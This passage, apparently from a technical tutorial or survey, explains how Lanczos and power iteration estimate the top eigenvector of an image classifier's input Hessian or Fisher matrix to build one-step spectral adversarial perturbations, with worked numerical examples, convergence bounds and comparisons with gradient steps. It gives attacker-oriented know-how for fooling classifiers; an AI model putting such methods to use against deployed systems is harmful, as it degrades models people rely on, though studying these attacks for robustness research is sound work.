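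After m products, q₁ to q_m form an orthonormal basis of the Krylov subspace, the span of b, Hb, H²b and so on up to H^{m−1}b. Step 4 makes the new vector orthogonal to the last two basis vectors only, but in exact arithmetic it is then orthogonal to all of them. The reason is symmetry. For an earlier vector q_j, the inner product of Hq_i with q_j equals that of q_i with Hq_j. The vector Hq_j is a combination of q₁ to q_{j+1}, and q_i is orthogonal to all of those unless j is at least i − 1. Rearranging step 4 gives the three-term recurrence

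Hq_i = β_{i−1} q_{i−1} + α_i q_i + β_i q_{i+1}

In the new basis, H therefore becomes an m-by-m tridiagonal matrix T. It has α₁ to α_m on its diagonal, β₁ to β_{m−1} directly above and below the diagonal, and zeros elsewhere. Computing the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of T takes almost no time when m is 20 or 50.

Suppose s is a unit eigenvector of T with eigenvalue θ. Then θ is a Ritz value, an estimate of an eigenvalue of H. The matching Ritz vector is

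u = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + s_m q_m

The largest Ritz value is the greatest curvature along any direction in the Krylov subspace. It never falls as the subspace grows, and it never exceeds the true top eigenvalue.

Ruhe, in *Lanczos Method*, derives an error estimate that needs no further product. Applying the recurrence to u makes every term cancel except one:

Hu − θu = β_m s_m q_{m+1}

The left side is the residual, which is zero for an exact eigenvector. Its length is β_m|s_m|, the last β times the size of the last component of the eigenvector of T. It is sensible to stop when this length falls below a chosen fraction of θ, such as 1%.

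A small residual shows that some eigenvalue of H lies within that distance of θ, but Hochstenbach and van der Vorst warn that this eigenvalue may not be the largest. This can happen when the start vector has no component along the top eigenvector, because multiplying by H cannot add one. The two-input bowl from the background section is an extreme case. If the start vector is the bowl's shallow direction, (1, −1), the first product returns the same vector, β₁ is zero, and the method stops with a residual of zero and a Ritz value of 1 instead of 9.

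The iteration usually starts from a vector of normally distributed random numbers to ensure, with probability one, that it has some component along every eigenvector. Netlib's *Algorithm*, a page from an online guide to eigenvalue methods, recommends starting from a good guess where one is available. An attacker's obvious guess is the loss gradient, but at the point (1, −1) of the bowl the gradient lies exactly along the wrong eigenvector. Adding a small random vector to the gradient avoids this problem.

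### A worked run

The three-class matrix from the previous section, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, is small enough to work through by hand. The logit gradients are orthonormal in this example, so A can be used in place of H. The starting vector (1, 0, 0) points along the gradient of the first logit.

The first product is the first column of the matrix, (0.24, −0.18, −0.06). Its component along q₁ is α₁ = 0.24. Subtracting that component leaves (0, −0.18, −0.06), which has length β₁ = 0.1897, so q₂ = (0, −0.949, −0.316).

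The second product, Aq₂, is (0.190, −0.190, 0), and α₂ = 0.18. Subtracting 0.18q₂ and 0.1897q₁ leaves (0, −0.019, 0.057), which has length β₂ = 0.0600. Dividing by β₂ gives q₃ = (0, −0.316, 0.949). T now has rows (0.24, 0.1897) and (0.1897, 0.18). Its larger eigenvalue is 0.4021, with eigenvector s = (0.760, 0.650). The residual estimate is 0.0600 × 0.650 = 0.0390.

The third product gives α₃ = 0.12, and the subtraction leaves the zero vector, so β₃ = 0. The iteration is finished, and the top Ritz value is the exact eigenvalue, 0.4075.

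| Products | α | β | Top Ritz value | Residual | Angle between Ritz vector and top eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.1897 | 0.2400 | 0.1897 | 42.0° |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.0600 | 0.4021 | 0.0390 | 7.9° |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.4075 | 0 | 0° |

After two products, the eigenvalue is only 1.3% too low, but the direction is still 7.9 degrees off.

After m products, the attacker can improve the direction without another pass through the network by replacing u with Hu, which multiplies the estimate by H once more. The residual formula gives Hu = θu + β_m s_m q_{m+1}, and every quantity on the right is already known. In the example, this reduces the error after two products from 7.9 to 2.5 degrees.

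### Comparison with power iteration

Power iteration is the simplest alternative. It multiplies a vector by the matrix, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Zhao and colleagues' pseudocode for OSSA uses power iteration, although they also tested Lanczos.

On the three-class matrix, power iteration from the same start estimates the eigenvalue as 0.4015 after two products and 0.4068 after three, while Lanczos iteration gives 0.4021 and 0.4075. After two products, power iteration's direction is 2.8 degrees off, which is better than the plain Ritz vector, because power iteration has applied the second product to its estimate, but slightly worse than Hu. The two methods differ little here because the second eigenvalue is only a third of the first.

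The difference between Lanczos and power iteration grows as the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and the next largest, λ₂, approach each other. If no negative eigenvalue is larger in magnitude than λ₂, each step of power iteration multiplies the size of the unwanted part of the vector, relative to the part along the top eigenvector, by at most λ₂/λ₁.

Lanczos iteration does better than power iteration because it keeps every vector. Each vector in the Krylov subspace has the form P(H)b, where P is a polynomial of degree at most m − 1. Applying P(H) multiplies the component of b along each eigenvector by P(λ), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. Power iteration always uses the polynomial λ^{m−1}, while Lanczos iteration uses the one that gives the highest curvature, which has to be large at λ₁ and small at the other eigenvalues.

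Chebyshev polynomials show how good such a polynomial can be. The Chebyshev polynomial C_k of degree k stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, and grows very quickly outside it. Mapping the interval from λ_d to λ₂ onto the interval from −1 to 1 leads to the Kaniel-Paige-Saad bound, which Urschel states as

(λ₁ − θ) / (λ₁ − λ_d) ≤ [tan φ / C_{m−1}(1 + 2γ)]², where γ = (λ₁ − λ₂)/(λ₂ − λ_d)

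Here θ is the top Ritz value after m products, and φ is the angle between the start vector and the top eigenvector. For a random start with d = 150,528, tan φ is typically about 388, so the start vector is nearly orthogonal to the top eigenvector. The table shows the polynomial degree sufficient to reduce the orthogonal component to a tenth of the component along the top eigenvector when λ_d is zero. Each degree requires one product.

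| λ₂/λ₁ | Degree for power iteration | Degree for a Chebyshev polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 79 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 823 | 45 |

A better start vector also helps, though less. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.43 between the gradient and the top eigenvector on CIFAR-10. At that cosine, starting from the gradient instead of a random vector reduces tan φ from about 55 to 2.1. With λ₂/λ₁ at 0.9, the required Chebyshev degree drops from 11 to 6.

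The Kaniel-Paige-Saad bound becomes useless when the gap is tiny, because C_{m−1}(1 + 2γ) is then close to 1. Urschel therefore also discusses bounds that hold whatever the gap. One of them, due to Kuczynski and Wozniakowski, limits the average relative error in the eigenvalue for a random start and a positive definite matrix to

0.103 · ln²(d(m − 1)⁴) / (m − 1)²

For an ImageNet-sized input, this is 16% after 20 products and 3% after 50. These worst-case figures apply to the eigenvalue but not the eigenvector.

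### Close eigenvalues spoil the direction first

Suppose the estimate u is a mixture of the top two eigenvectors, at an angle φ from the first. Its curvature is

uᵀHu = λ₁ − (λ₁ − λ₂) sin²φ

If λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.99, the curvature along a vector halfway between their eigenvectors is 0.995. This is within half a percent of λ₁, even though the vector is 45 degrees away from the top eigenvector.

The stopping rule has the same weakness. By a standard bound, the sine of the angle between u and the top eigenvector is at most the residual divided by the distance from θ to the nearest other eigenvalue. With a residual of 1% of λ₁, the angle is at most about 1 degree when λ₂/λ₁ is 0.5 and about 6 degrees when it is 0.9, but the bound allows any angle when it is 0.99.

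An attacker does not know λ₂, and the second Ritz value can be a poor substitute. *Convergence of the Lanczos Process* explains that inner eigenvalues converge later because the bound for the second eigenvalue uses a polynomial of one degree lower. In the three-class run, the second Ritz value after two products is 0.018, far below the true 0.1325. Using it overstates the gap, so the formula gives an error bound of 5.8 degrees when the actual error is 7.9 degrees. An attacker who needs a reliable direction should continue until the second Ritz value has also settled.

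If the aim is only to maximise the second-order term, a mixture of two eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues is almost as good as the top one. But the two eigenvectors can shift probability between different classes, so runs with different random starts may produce quite different perturbations for the same image. The measured angle between the top eigenvector and the gradient can vary between runs for the same reason. For the weight Hessian, Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026) similarly note in *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* that the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors can remain stable during training while the individual eigenvectors rotate within it or swap places.

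With orthonormal logit gradients, the gap between the top two eigenvalues is smallest where the classifier is least certain. If three classes each have probability 1/3, the eigenvalues of A are 1/3, 1/3 and 0, so the top two are tied. Lanczos iteration then finds the direction (2, −1, −1) if it starts from (1, 0, 0), and (−1, 2, −1) if it starts from (0, 1, 0). Both are correct, though they lie along lines 60 degrees apart. In the idealised confident case that Singla and colleagues analysed, the gap is so wide that a few Hessian-vector products are enough, but the eigenvector is nearly parallel to the gradient and so adds little to it.

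Block Lanczos, which starts from several vectors, can find all the eigenvectors of a repeated eigenvalue. According to the online guide at Netlib, its convergence depends on the gap to eigenvalues further down the spectrum, which is usually wider, but the same number of basis vectors gives a polynomial of lower degree.

### A ReLU classifier ends the iteration within K steps

The three-class run ended after three products, and a run on any ReLU classifier with K classes ends after at most K. Away from the borders between linear regions, H has at most K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. The start vector b is therefore the sum of a part n that H sends to zero and components along at most K − 1 eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. Multiplying by H removes n and rescales the other components, so every vector H^j b lies in the span of n and those eigenvectors, which has at most K dimensions. The Krylov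 subspace therefore stops growing within K products, β becomes zero, and the Ritz values are exact eigenvalues of H.

For CIFAR-10 this means at most 10 products, even though H has 3,072 rows. For ImageNet the limit is 1,000, which is too many to be practical, so the attacker relies on the convergence bounds instead. Zhao and colleagues make this point more loosely when they attribute their implementation's efficiency to the low dimension of the space of class probabilities.

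Starting from the gradient saves one more product. The gradient is Jᵀ(p − y), and the entries of p − y sum to zero. The gradient therefore lies in the span of the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, so n is zero and the iteration ends within K − 1 steps. In the three-class example with class 1 as the true label, this start gives an estimate of 0.4015 after one product and the exact value, 0.4075, after two. With two classes, the gradient is the top eigenvector, up to sign.

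In a network with smooth activations or attention layers, H can have up to d nonzero eigenvalues, so this argument does not apply to H. It still holds for F, whose rank is at most K − 1 in any softmax classifier.

### Rounding and duplicate eigenvalues

In floating-point arithmetic, β does not reach exactly zero. Dividing a tiny w by its length β turns rounding error into a unit-length basis vector, so a program should stop once β is comparable to the rounding error in the Hessian-vector product.

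The basis vectors also gradually lose their orthogonality. Step 4 of the algorithm orthogonalizes each new vector only against the last two, and its orthogonality to the earlier ones depends on exact arithmetic. Netlib's *Reorthogonalization* explains that the loss begins when a Ritz value converges. New basis vectors then pick up a component along the corresponding eigenvector, and a second copy of its eigenvalue soon appears among the eigenvalues of T.

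These copies do limited harm to an attacker who wants only the top eigenvector. According to *Accuracy of the Finite Precision Lanczos Process*, converged eigenvalues of T are still essentially eigenvalues of the original matrix, even if some appear more than once. But a duplicate of the top eigenvalue looks like an exact tie, which ruins any estimate of the gap between the top two eigenvalues. It also ruins a list of the largest few, such as the one Zhao and colleagues use to detect attacks. According to Netlib's *Algorithm* page, the residual estimate can also become too small, because the Ritz vector may no longer have length 1. Dividing the estimate by the vector's actual length corrects this.

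As a rough rule, the overlap between a new basis vector and a converging Ritz vector is about the relative rounding error divided by the relative residual. In single precision the rounding error is about 0.00000006, so at a residual of 1% the overlap is about 0.000006, and an attacker who stops there will hardly notice any loss of orthogonality. In bfloat16 the rounding error is about 0.004, and the overlap at the same residual would be around 0.4. The basis vectors should therefore stay in single precision even if the network runs in a lower-precision format, although rounding in the Hessian-vector products still limits the accuracy.

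Full reorthogonalisation is the simplest remedy. After each step, the program computes the inner product of the new vector with every earlier basis vector and subtracts those components. Netlib's *Full Reorthogonalization* (2000) advises repeating the subtraction if it shortens the vector to less than about 0.71 of its previous length. The work grows with the number of basis vectors but is small for an attack. At the twentieth step on an ImageNet-sized input, it takes about 12 million operations, whereas one pass through a typical ImageNet network takes billions.

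For long runs on larger matrices, *The Lanczos algorithm with selective orthogonalization* (Parlett and Scott, 1979) proposes a method that needs less computation. The errors point mainly along Ritz vectors that have already converged, so the method removes only those directions from each new basis vector. This prevents duplicates with little more computation than the plain algorithm. A related approach estimates the loss of orthogonality during the run and corrects it only when it passes a threshold. The Netlib account cites a proof that T remains fully accurate if the loss stays below that threshold.

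A third option is to let the duplicates appear and delete them afterwards. Netlib's *Local Reorthogonalization and Detecting Spurious Ritz Values* describes a test by Jane Cullum that compares the eigenvalues of T with those of the same matrix without its first row and column. An eigenvalue that occurs once in T and also occurs in the smaller matrix is spurious. This approach suits problems whose full basis is too large to store.

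### Memory and restarts

The Ritz vector is a combination of all the basis vectors, so the attacker has to store or recompute them. One vector for a 224x224 colour image takes 0.6 MB in single precision, and twenty take 12 MB. A batch of 128 images therefore needs only about 1.5 GB. Each image has its own α, β and T, but the network can process all the products together, as long as no layer mixes information between images.

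Restarts limit memory use when a run needs many more steps. For their Lanczos implementation, Zhao and colleagues cite a restarted method from *An implicitly restarted Lanczos method for large symmetric eigenvalue problems* (Calvetti, Reichel and Sorensen, 1994). The method fixes the number of basis vectors in advance, at somewhat more than the number of eigenvectors wanted, and reorthogonalises them. When the basis is full, it replaces the start vector b with P(H)b, where P is a polynomial that suppresses the unwanted directions. The restart is implicit because the program computes the new start vector and the first few vectors of the new basis by recombining the vectors it already has. It needs no new Hessian-vector products until it extends the basis again.

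Wu and Simon (2000), in *Thick-Restart Lanczos Method for Large Symmetric Eigenvalue Problems*, restart more simply by keeping the best Ritz vectors from the previous round and building the new basis on them. Both methods save memory by discarding part of the Krylov subspace, so they may need more products than a single long run. For a one-step attack on an ordinary image, restarting could save at most 12 MB, so there is little reason to do it.

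Lanczos iteration is also practical on deep networks. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) used it with Hessian-vector products to compute top eigenvectors of the input Hessian for 110-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Some of the training images contained a small planted pattern and had false labels. When the share of these images was large enough, the pattern was visible in the top eigenvector. This is some evidence that the eigenvector reflects what the network has learned and is not just numerical noise.

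### Negative eigenvalues

In a network with smooth activations, H can have negative eigenvalues, so its algebraically largest eigenvalue might not be the largest in magnitude. The attacker needs the algebraically largest one.

Suppose the eigenvalues of H are 1, 0.5 and −1.2. Power iteration converges to the eigenvector for −1.2, because repeated multiplication by H amplifies the component with the largest-magnitude eigenvalue the most. Adding 1.2 times the identity matrix to H changes the eigenvalues to 2.2, 1.7 and 0 but keeps the same eigenvectors, so power iteration converges to the eigenvector whose original eigenvalue was 1. However, the ratio that governs convergence is then 1.7/2.2, or 0.77, instead of 0.5, so power iteration needs between two and three times as many products as it would without the negative eigenvalue.

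Lanczos iteration needs no shift, because adding a multiple of the identity to the Hessian changes every Ritz value by the same amount and leaves the Ritz vectors unchanged. The method approximates both ends of the spectrum at once, and the attacker takes the algebraically largest Ritz value θ. A large negative eigenvalue still slows convergence, because the Kaniel-Paige-Saad bound depends on γ, the gap between the top two eigenvalues divided by the spread of all but the largest. Netlib's *Convergence Properties* (2000) makes the same point in general terms. In this example γ is 0.5/1.7, or 0.29, but it would be 1 if the smallest eigenvalue were zero.

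The curvature library of Dangel and colleagues can pass its matrices to SciPy to compute eigenvalues. SciPy's routine for symmetric matrices, `eigsh`, returns the eigenvalues of largest magnitude unless the user sets `which="LA"` (largest algebraic). With the default, an attack on a smooth network may use a direction of strong negative curvature without any error message.

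## From the top eigenvector to a one-step perturbation, and how it differs from a gradient step

For a small perturbation δ, the KL divergence between the outputs at x and x + δ is about ½δᵀFδ, with no first-order term. OSSA chooses the δ of a given length that maximizes this quadratic form, so the loss gradient does not affect the line along which the image moves. The resulting step is identical to a gradient step on some inputs and perpendicular to it on others.

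### The one-step spectral attack

Zhao and colleagues maximise δᵀFδ subject to ‖δ‖₂ = ε. (In their paper ε is the squared length. Here it is the length.) With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the derivative of δᵀFδ − λ(δᵀδ − ε²) is zero when

Fδ = λδ

Every candidate is therefore an eigenvector of F, and the quadratic form equals λε² there. The best candidates are εu and −εu, where u is the top eigenvector, and the divergence they produce is about ½λ₁ε². The attack has three steps:

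1. Estimate u by Lanczos or power iteration.
2. Multiply it by ε.
3. Compare the loss at x + εu with the loss at x, and reverse the perturbation if the loss has not risen.

"One-step" means that the image moves once, however many products the estimate of u takes.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that this perturbation is optimal, but only in the weak sense that the network does not shrink it when we measure its length with F at the input and with the matching Fisher matrix at the output. Their proof works for any direction orthogonal to the null space of F, including the gradient, so the gradient step is equally optimal by this definition.

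### Choosing the sign

The quadratic form has the same value at εu and −εu, but the loss usually does not. In a ReLU network, where H = F, the second-order approximation is

L(x ± εu) ≈ L(x) ± ε gᵀu + ½λ₁ε²

The better sign makes gᵀu positive, and finding it takes one gradient and one inner product. With this sign, the loss cannot fall while the step stays inside one linear region, because the loss is convex there.

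The pseudocode for OSSA uses a different test. It evaluates the loss at x + u, with u still at length 1, and reverses u only if the loss has not risen. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06, and the first is correct. A unit step along u raises the second logit by 3, lowers the third by 3 and leaves the first unchanged. The loss rises by 0.53 at x + u and by 0.75 at x − u, so the test keeps u even though −u raises the loss more. At a budget of 0.1, a step along u lowers the loss by 0.0016, while a step along −u raises it by 0.0106. An attacker should therefore rescale the eigenvector to the budget before comparing the loss for both signs.

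Without the true label, an attacker can use the predicted class, or choose the sign with the larger KL divergence. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) analyses the second option for a linear two-class model with weight vector w. The two divergences agree to second order, but their difference at third order is

⅓ p₁p₂(p₁ − p₂) ε³‖w‖³

where class 1 is the more likely class. The step towards the decision boundary gives the larger divergence. With p₁ = 0.9 and a step that changes the difference between the logits by 0.5, the exact divergences are 0.0129 towards the boundary and 0.0099 away from it.

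### Virtual adversarial training

The eigenvector perturbation is older than OSSA. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) derived it in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* to train smoother classifiers. They wanted the perturbation that changes the output distribution most, so that training could penalise the change. The method is called "virtual" because it uses the model's own prediction in place of a label, which lets it work on unlabelled data too.

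A gradient step from δ = 0 has no direction to follow, because the gradient of the KL divergence is zero there. The method instead starts from a random unit vector d, computes the gradient of the divergence at a tiny displacement ξd, and rescales the result to length ε. Since the gradient is zero at δ = 0, the gradient at ξd is approximately ξFd. This is one step of power iteration, with the product Fd approximated by a finite difference.

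OSSA and virtual adversarial training use the same Fisher matrix, since both take the second derivative of the same divergence at zero displacement, although Zhao and colleagues write that the matrices differ. The methods differ in that OSSA iterates until the eigenvector converges, computes products from class gradients, and uses the label to choose a sign. Virtual adversarial training keeps whichever sign the random vector gives.

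Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, report that one power step was enough for good results on several benchmarks. That is a finding about training, and it leaves open how close one step comes to the eigenvector. If the logit gradients are orthonormal, the typical error is easy to calculate:

| Case | Median angle from the top eigenvector after one step |
|---|---|
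| Three classes, probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 18° |
| 10 classes, confident prediction, equal rivals | 22° |
| 1,000 classes, confident prediction, equal rivals | 3° |
| Two nonzero eigenvalues in the ratio 0.9 | 42° |

"Equal rivals" means that all the other classes have the same small probability. The accuracy of a single step of power iteration, like that of a longer run, depends on the gap between the top eigenvalue and the next one. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) still uses a single step, in a classifier of radio signals, and claims that this step effectively aligns the perturbation with the dominant eigenvector. It would not do so in the case shown in the last row of the table.

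The displacement ξ is another source of error because it is small enough for rounding to matter. Miyato and colleagues set it to 0.000001 in all their 2017 experiments. Adding ξd to a CIFAR-sized image in single precision leaves many of the brighter pixels unchanged. The 2015 paper mentions Pearlmutter's exact method but rejects it as awkward to implement in some software of the time.

### Why taking signs is a heuristic

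The derivation of OSSA depends on the l2 norm. Under an l-infinity budget, each pixel can move by up to ε independently of the others. The best choice for the linear term gᵀδ is δ = ε sign(g), because each pixel contributes separately. In δᵀFδ the pixels interact, so the best direction for one depends on how the others move.

A quadratic form without negative eigenvalues reaches its maximum at a corner of the l-infinity budget, where every pixel moves by exactly ε. There are 2^d corners, and finding the best one is NP-hard for a general matrix. The perturbation ε sign(u) is one of these corners, but it isn't guaranteed to be a good one.

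A three-pixel matrix is enough to show the failure:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Pixel 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Pixel 3 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |

The top eigenvector is about (0.995, 0.068, −0.068), so nearly all of its weight is on the first pixel. Taking its signs gives (1, 1, −1), where the quadratic form is 4.0, compared with 6.8 at (1, 1, 1). Taking signs makes the second and third entries as large as the first, and at that size the quadratic form is larger when those two pixels change in the same direction.

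Rounding to signs also changes the direction. If the entries of u are roughly normally distributed, sign(u) points about 37 degrees away from u. Rounding changes the gradient's direction too, but the gradient's sign vector is the exact solution for the linear term. With two classes, F has rank one, so taking signs is also exact for the eigenvector.

Wei and colleagues use this heuristic. They derive the top eigenvector u of F on an l2 sphere, then train on x + ε sign(u). Their algorithm uses whichever of the two signs the eigenvector routine returns, without checking which one raises the loss, so some of the training perturbations may make the correct class more likely.

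An alternative is to build the l-infinity budget into the iteration. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, use a generalised power method for this purpose. They applied it to the Jacobians of hidden layers, to find one perturbation that works on many images. For the quadratic form of F, their method becomes

δ ← ε sign(Fδ)

A step never lowers δᵀFδ, because the form is convex, but the iteration can stop at a corner that does not maximize it. In the three-pixel example, the value stays at 4.0 if the iteration starts from the signs of the eigenvector and at 6.8 if it starts from (1, 1, 1), so an attacker would need to try several starts.

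### Putting the gradient back

Back on the l2 sphere, the second-order approximation of the loss includes the gradient. An attacker who trusts that approximation should solve

maximise gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ subject to ‖δ‖₂ = ε

Apart from a change of sign, this is the trust-region subproblem of numerical optimisation. Carmon and Duchi (2018), in *Analysis of Krylov Subspace Solutions of Regularized Nonconvex Quadratic Problems*, state its optimality condition for minimisation. For maximisation, δ is a solution exactly when it has length ε and some number μ satisfies

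(μI − H)δ = g, with μ ≥ λ₁

The equation comes from setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero. The inequality rules out stationary points that are not maxima. Let γ_i = gᵀu_i be the component of the gradient along the i-th eigenvector. If μ is larger than λ₁, then

δ = Σ_i γ_i/(μ − λ_i) u_i

The budget determines μ. A small budget requires a large μ, which makes all the divisors nearly equal, so δ is almost a gradient step. As the budget grows, μ approaches λ₁, the first divisor approaches zero, and the top eigenvector dominates δ. The gradient step and OSSA are therefore the two extremes of one family. OSSA is right in the limit of large budgets, but the second-order approximation is least reliable there.

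### When the two directions coincide

With two classes, ignoring the gradient costs an attacker nothing. Let w = ∇z₁ − ∇z₂ be the difference between the logit gradients. The softmax matrix A has p₁p₂ on its diagonal and −p₁p₂ elsewhere, so

F = JᵀAJ = p₁p₂ wwᵀ

This matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, p₁p₂‖w‖², and its eigenvector is w/‖w‖. If class 1 is correct, the gradient is

g = (p₁ − 1)∇z₁ + p₂∇z₂ = −p₂w

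The gradient lies along the same line as the eigenvector, and the sign rule makes the eigenvector point in the gradient's direction. OSSA and the l2 gradient step therefore produce the same perturbation for any differentiable two-class network, although the gradient is quicker to compute. If the network has smooth activations, the result still holds for F but not necessarily for H.

Singla and colleagues extend the result to many classes under three conditions:

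- The network is piecewise linear.
- Each of the K − 1 rival classes has the same probability ε (a probability here, not a budget).
- K grows without limit while Kε stays close to zero, so the prediction remains confident.

Singla and colleagues state in a theorem that H then approaches a rank-one matrix whose eigenvector is parallel to the gradient. Because the label is the predicted class, p − y is ε(1 − K, 1, …, 1), which is an eigenvector of A for its top eigenvalue, about Kε. They discard the smaller eigenvalues because their combined size, ε√(K − 2), is small next to Kε. This reduces H to a multiple of ggᵀ.

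The last step needs a condition missing from the theorem. The eigenvalues of H depend on J as well as A, and J may stretch the discarded directions enough to make up for their small eigenvalues. The argument works if ‖J‖₂² is much smaller than K‖Jᵀv‖², where v is the top unit eigenvector of A. Singla and colleagues checked the approximation on linear models with random weights and found the error fell quickly as the number of classes grew. Random weights make the logit gradients nearly orthogonal when the input has many dimensions, so the condition holds. If the logit gradients are orthonormal and the rivals are equally likely, the gradient and top eigenvector are parallel for any number of classes and any confidence.

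Their test on real images used 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. For each photograph, they maximised the first-order and second-order approximations of the loss, both with a penalty on ‖δ‖², then rescaled the two solutions to the same length and measured the difference between them. The solutions were close when the network was confident and could differ considerably when it was not. A second network with sigmoid units showed a similar trend. They did not measure the angle between the gradient and the top eigenvector.

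The agreement on confident images is weaker evidence of alignment between the gradient and the top eigenvector than it appears. The second-order solution is (μI − H)⁻¹g, as in the combined problem, except that Singla and colleagues set μ to λ₁ + 20 instead of deriving it from a budget. If λ₁ is 0.1, the divisors range from 20 to 20.1, so the first- and second-order solutions are within 0.15 degrees of each other regardless of the eigenvector's direction. Confident predictions tend to have small eigenvalues, so the solutions would agree closely even if the gradient and the eigenvector were orthogonal.

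### A confident prediction with orthogonal directions

Take an input with two values and a ReLU classifier with three classes. The logit gradients are (0, 0), (1, 3) and (1, −3), the probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the first class is correct. The gradient of the loss is

g = 0.05 × (1, 3) + 0.05 × (1, −3) = (0.1, 0)

The two rivals pull in opposite directions along the second axis, and their contributions cancel. In the Hessian they add up, because it contains squares of the logit gradients. The average logit gradient is (0.1, 0), so the covariance formula gives

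- first diagonal entry: 0.1 × 1² − 0.1² = 0.09
- second diagonal entry: 0.1 × 3² = 0.9
- off-diagonal entries: 0.05 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 0

The top eigenvector is therefore (0, 1), perpendicular to the gradient. A gradient step raises both rival logits slowly, while a step along the eigenvector raises one of them three times as fast and lowers the other.

The predicted class changes when the logit of one rival class has gained ln 18, or 2.89, on the logit of the first class. If the network stays linear, this takes a step of length 2.89 along the gradient but only 0.96 in either direction along the eigenvector. The shortest step that changes the class has length 0.91 and points along (1, 3) or (1, −3).

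The eigenvector step is better than the gradient step at only some budgets. The table gives the second-order estimate of the increase in loss for each pure step and for the solution of the combined problem.

| Budget | Gradient step | Eigenvector step | Combined solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0105 | 0.0045 | 0.0105 |
| 0.25 | 0.0278 | 0.0281 | 0.0343 |
| 0.5 | 0.0613 | 0.1125 | 0.1187 |
| 0.9 | 0.1265 | 0.3645 | 0.3707 |

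The combined solution is the gradient step for budgets below 0.123. Above that, its component along the gradient stays at 0.123 and the rest of the step lies along the eigenvector. The pure eigenvector step raises the loss more than the pure gradient step once the budget exceeds 0.247. At any budget from 0.123 upwards, the pure eigenvector step raises the loss by 0.0062 less than the combined solution does. This difference is 18% of the achievable increase at a budget of 0.25 but less than 2% at 0.9.

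The combined solution changes the predicted class at a budget of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the eigenvector and 0.91 for the shortest path. The gradient step raises the loss more only at budgets far too small for any perturbation to change the class. Which attack is better could therefore depend on whether the attacker measures success by the loss or by the fooling rate.

If the network is linear over the whole step, an attacker who has all the logit gradients needs neither method. The distance to the boundary with class k is (z₁ − z_k)/‖∇z₁ − ∇z_k‖, so the attacker can pick the class with the smallest distance. This requires a gradient for each of the K classes, so it becomes slow when K is large.

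The example also works with many classes, which is why the alignment theorem needs its missing condition. Suppose the first class stays at 0.9 and 1,000 rivals share the remaining 0.1 equally, half with logit gradient (1, 3) and half with (1, −3). The gradient and the Hessian are the same as before. As the rivals' total probability q shrinks towards zero, the two eigenvalues are q(1 − q) and 9q. All the theorem's stated conditions hold, but the top eigenvector is still orthogonal to the gradient, which contradicts the theorem's conclusion.

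A real network could come close to this pattern if its classes fell into two broad groups, such as animals and vehicles, and one input direction favoured the first group over the second. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.43 on CIFAR-10, which shows that substantial misalignment occurs in practice but not how much of it comes from correlated logit gradients.

### Solving the combined problem with Lanczos

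Lanczos iteration can solve the combined problem with about as many Hessian-vector products as it needs for the eigenvector. The attacker starts it from the gradient, so that g = ‖g‖q₁. After m products, the problem restricted to the Krylov subspace is to find a list s of m numbers with

(μI − T)s = ‖g‖(1, 0, …, 0)

where T is the tridiagonal matrix, s has length ε and μ is at least the largest eigenvalue of T. The length of s falls as μ rises, so a program can find μ by bisection. The perturbation is then

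δ = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + s_m q_m

The gradient term distinguishes the two directions, so the attacker needs no separate rule for the sign. For a ReLU classifier, the solution is exact after at most K − 1 products, as the eigenvector is, except in one case described below.

For longer runs, Carmon and Duchi prove that the shortfall from the best achievable increase, as a fraction of that increase, is at most

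36 exp(−4m √((μ − λ₁)/(μ − λ_d)))

Here μ is the value for the full problem and λ_d is the smallest eigenvalue. If λ_d is zero, each extra product reduces the bound about 17-fold when μ is twice λ₁, but only by about a third when μ is 1% above λ₁. Small budgets make μ large, so they need few products. Carmon and Duchi also prove a second bound, which falls roughly as 1/m² even when μ is close to λ₁.

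The exception is the "hard case". *The convergence of the Generalized Lanczos Trust-Region Method for the Trust-Region Subproblem* (2019) defines this, in the terms used here, as the case where the gradient is orthogonal to every top eigenvector and μ equals λ₁. The two-input example meets both conditions once the budget exceeds 0.123. Lanczos iteration started from the gradient stops after one product, as it did on the bowl in the previous section, and returns a plain gradient step, even at a budget of 0.9.

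Exact orthogonality is rare. *Extended-Krylov-subspace methods for trust-region and norm-regularization subproblems* (2025) reports meeting the hard case only in contrived examples, and adds a tiny random vector to the gradient as an optional precaution. Near-orthogonality is much less serious, because the second bound of Carmon and Duchi depends only logarithmically on the gradient's component along the top eigenvector. As a more thorough remedy, they describe building the subspace from both the gradient and a random vector.

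### Repeated gradient steps lean towards high curvature

Attacks that take many gradient steps also exploit curvature, without computing an eigenvector. Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic and each step adds a times the current gradient to the perturbation:

δ ← δ + a(g + Hδ)

Along the i-th eigenvector, this multiplies the existing component by 1 + aλ_i and adds aγ_i. Starting from zero, the component after m steps is a geometric sum:

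γ_i ((1 + aλ_i)^m − 1)/λ_i

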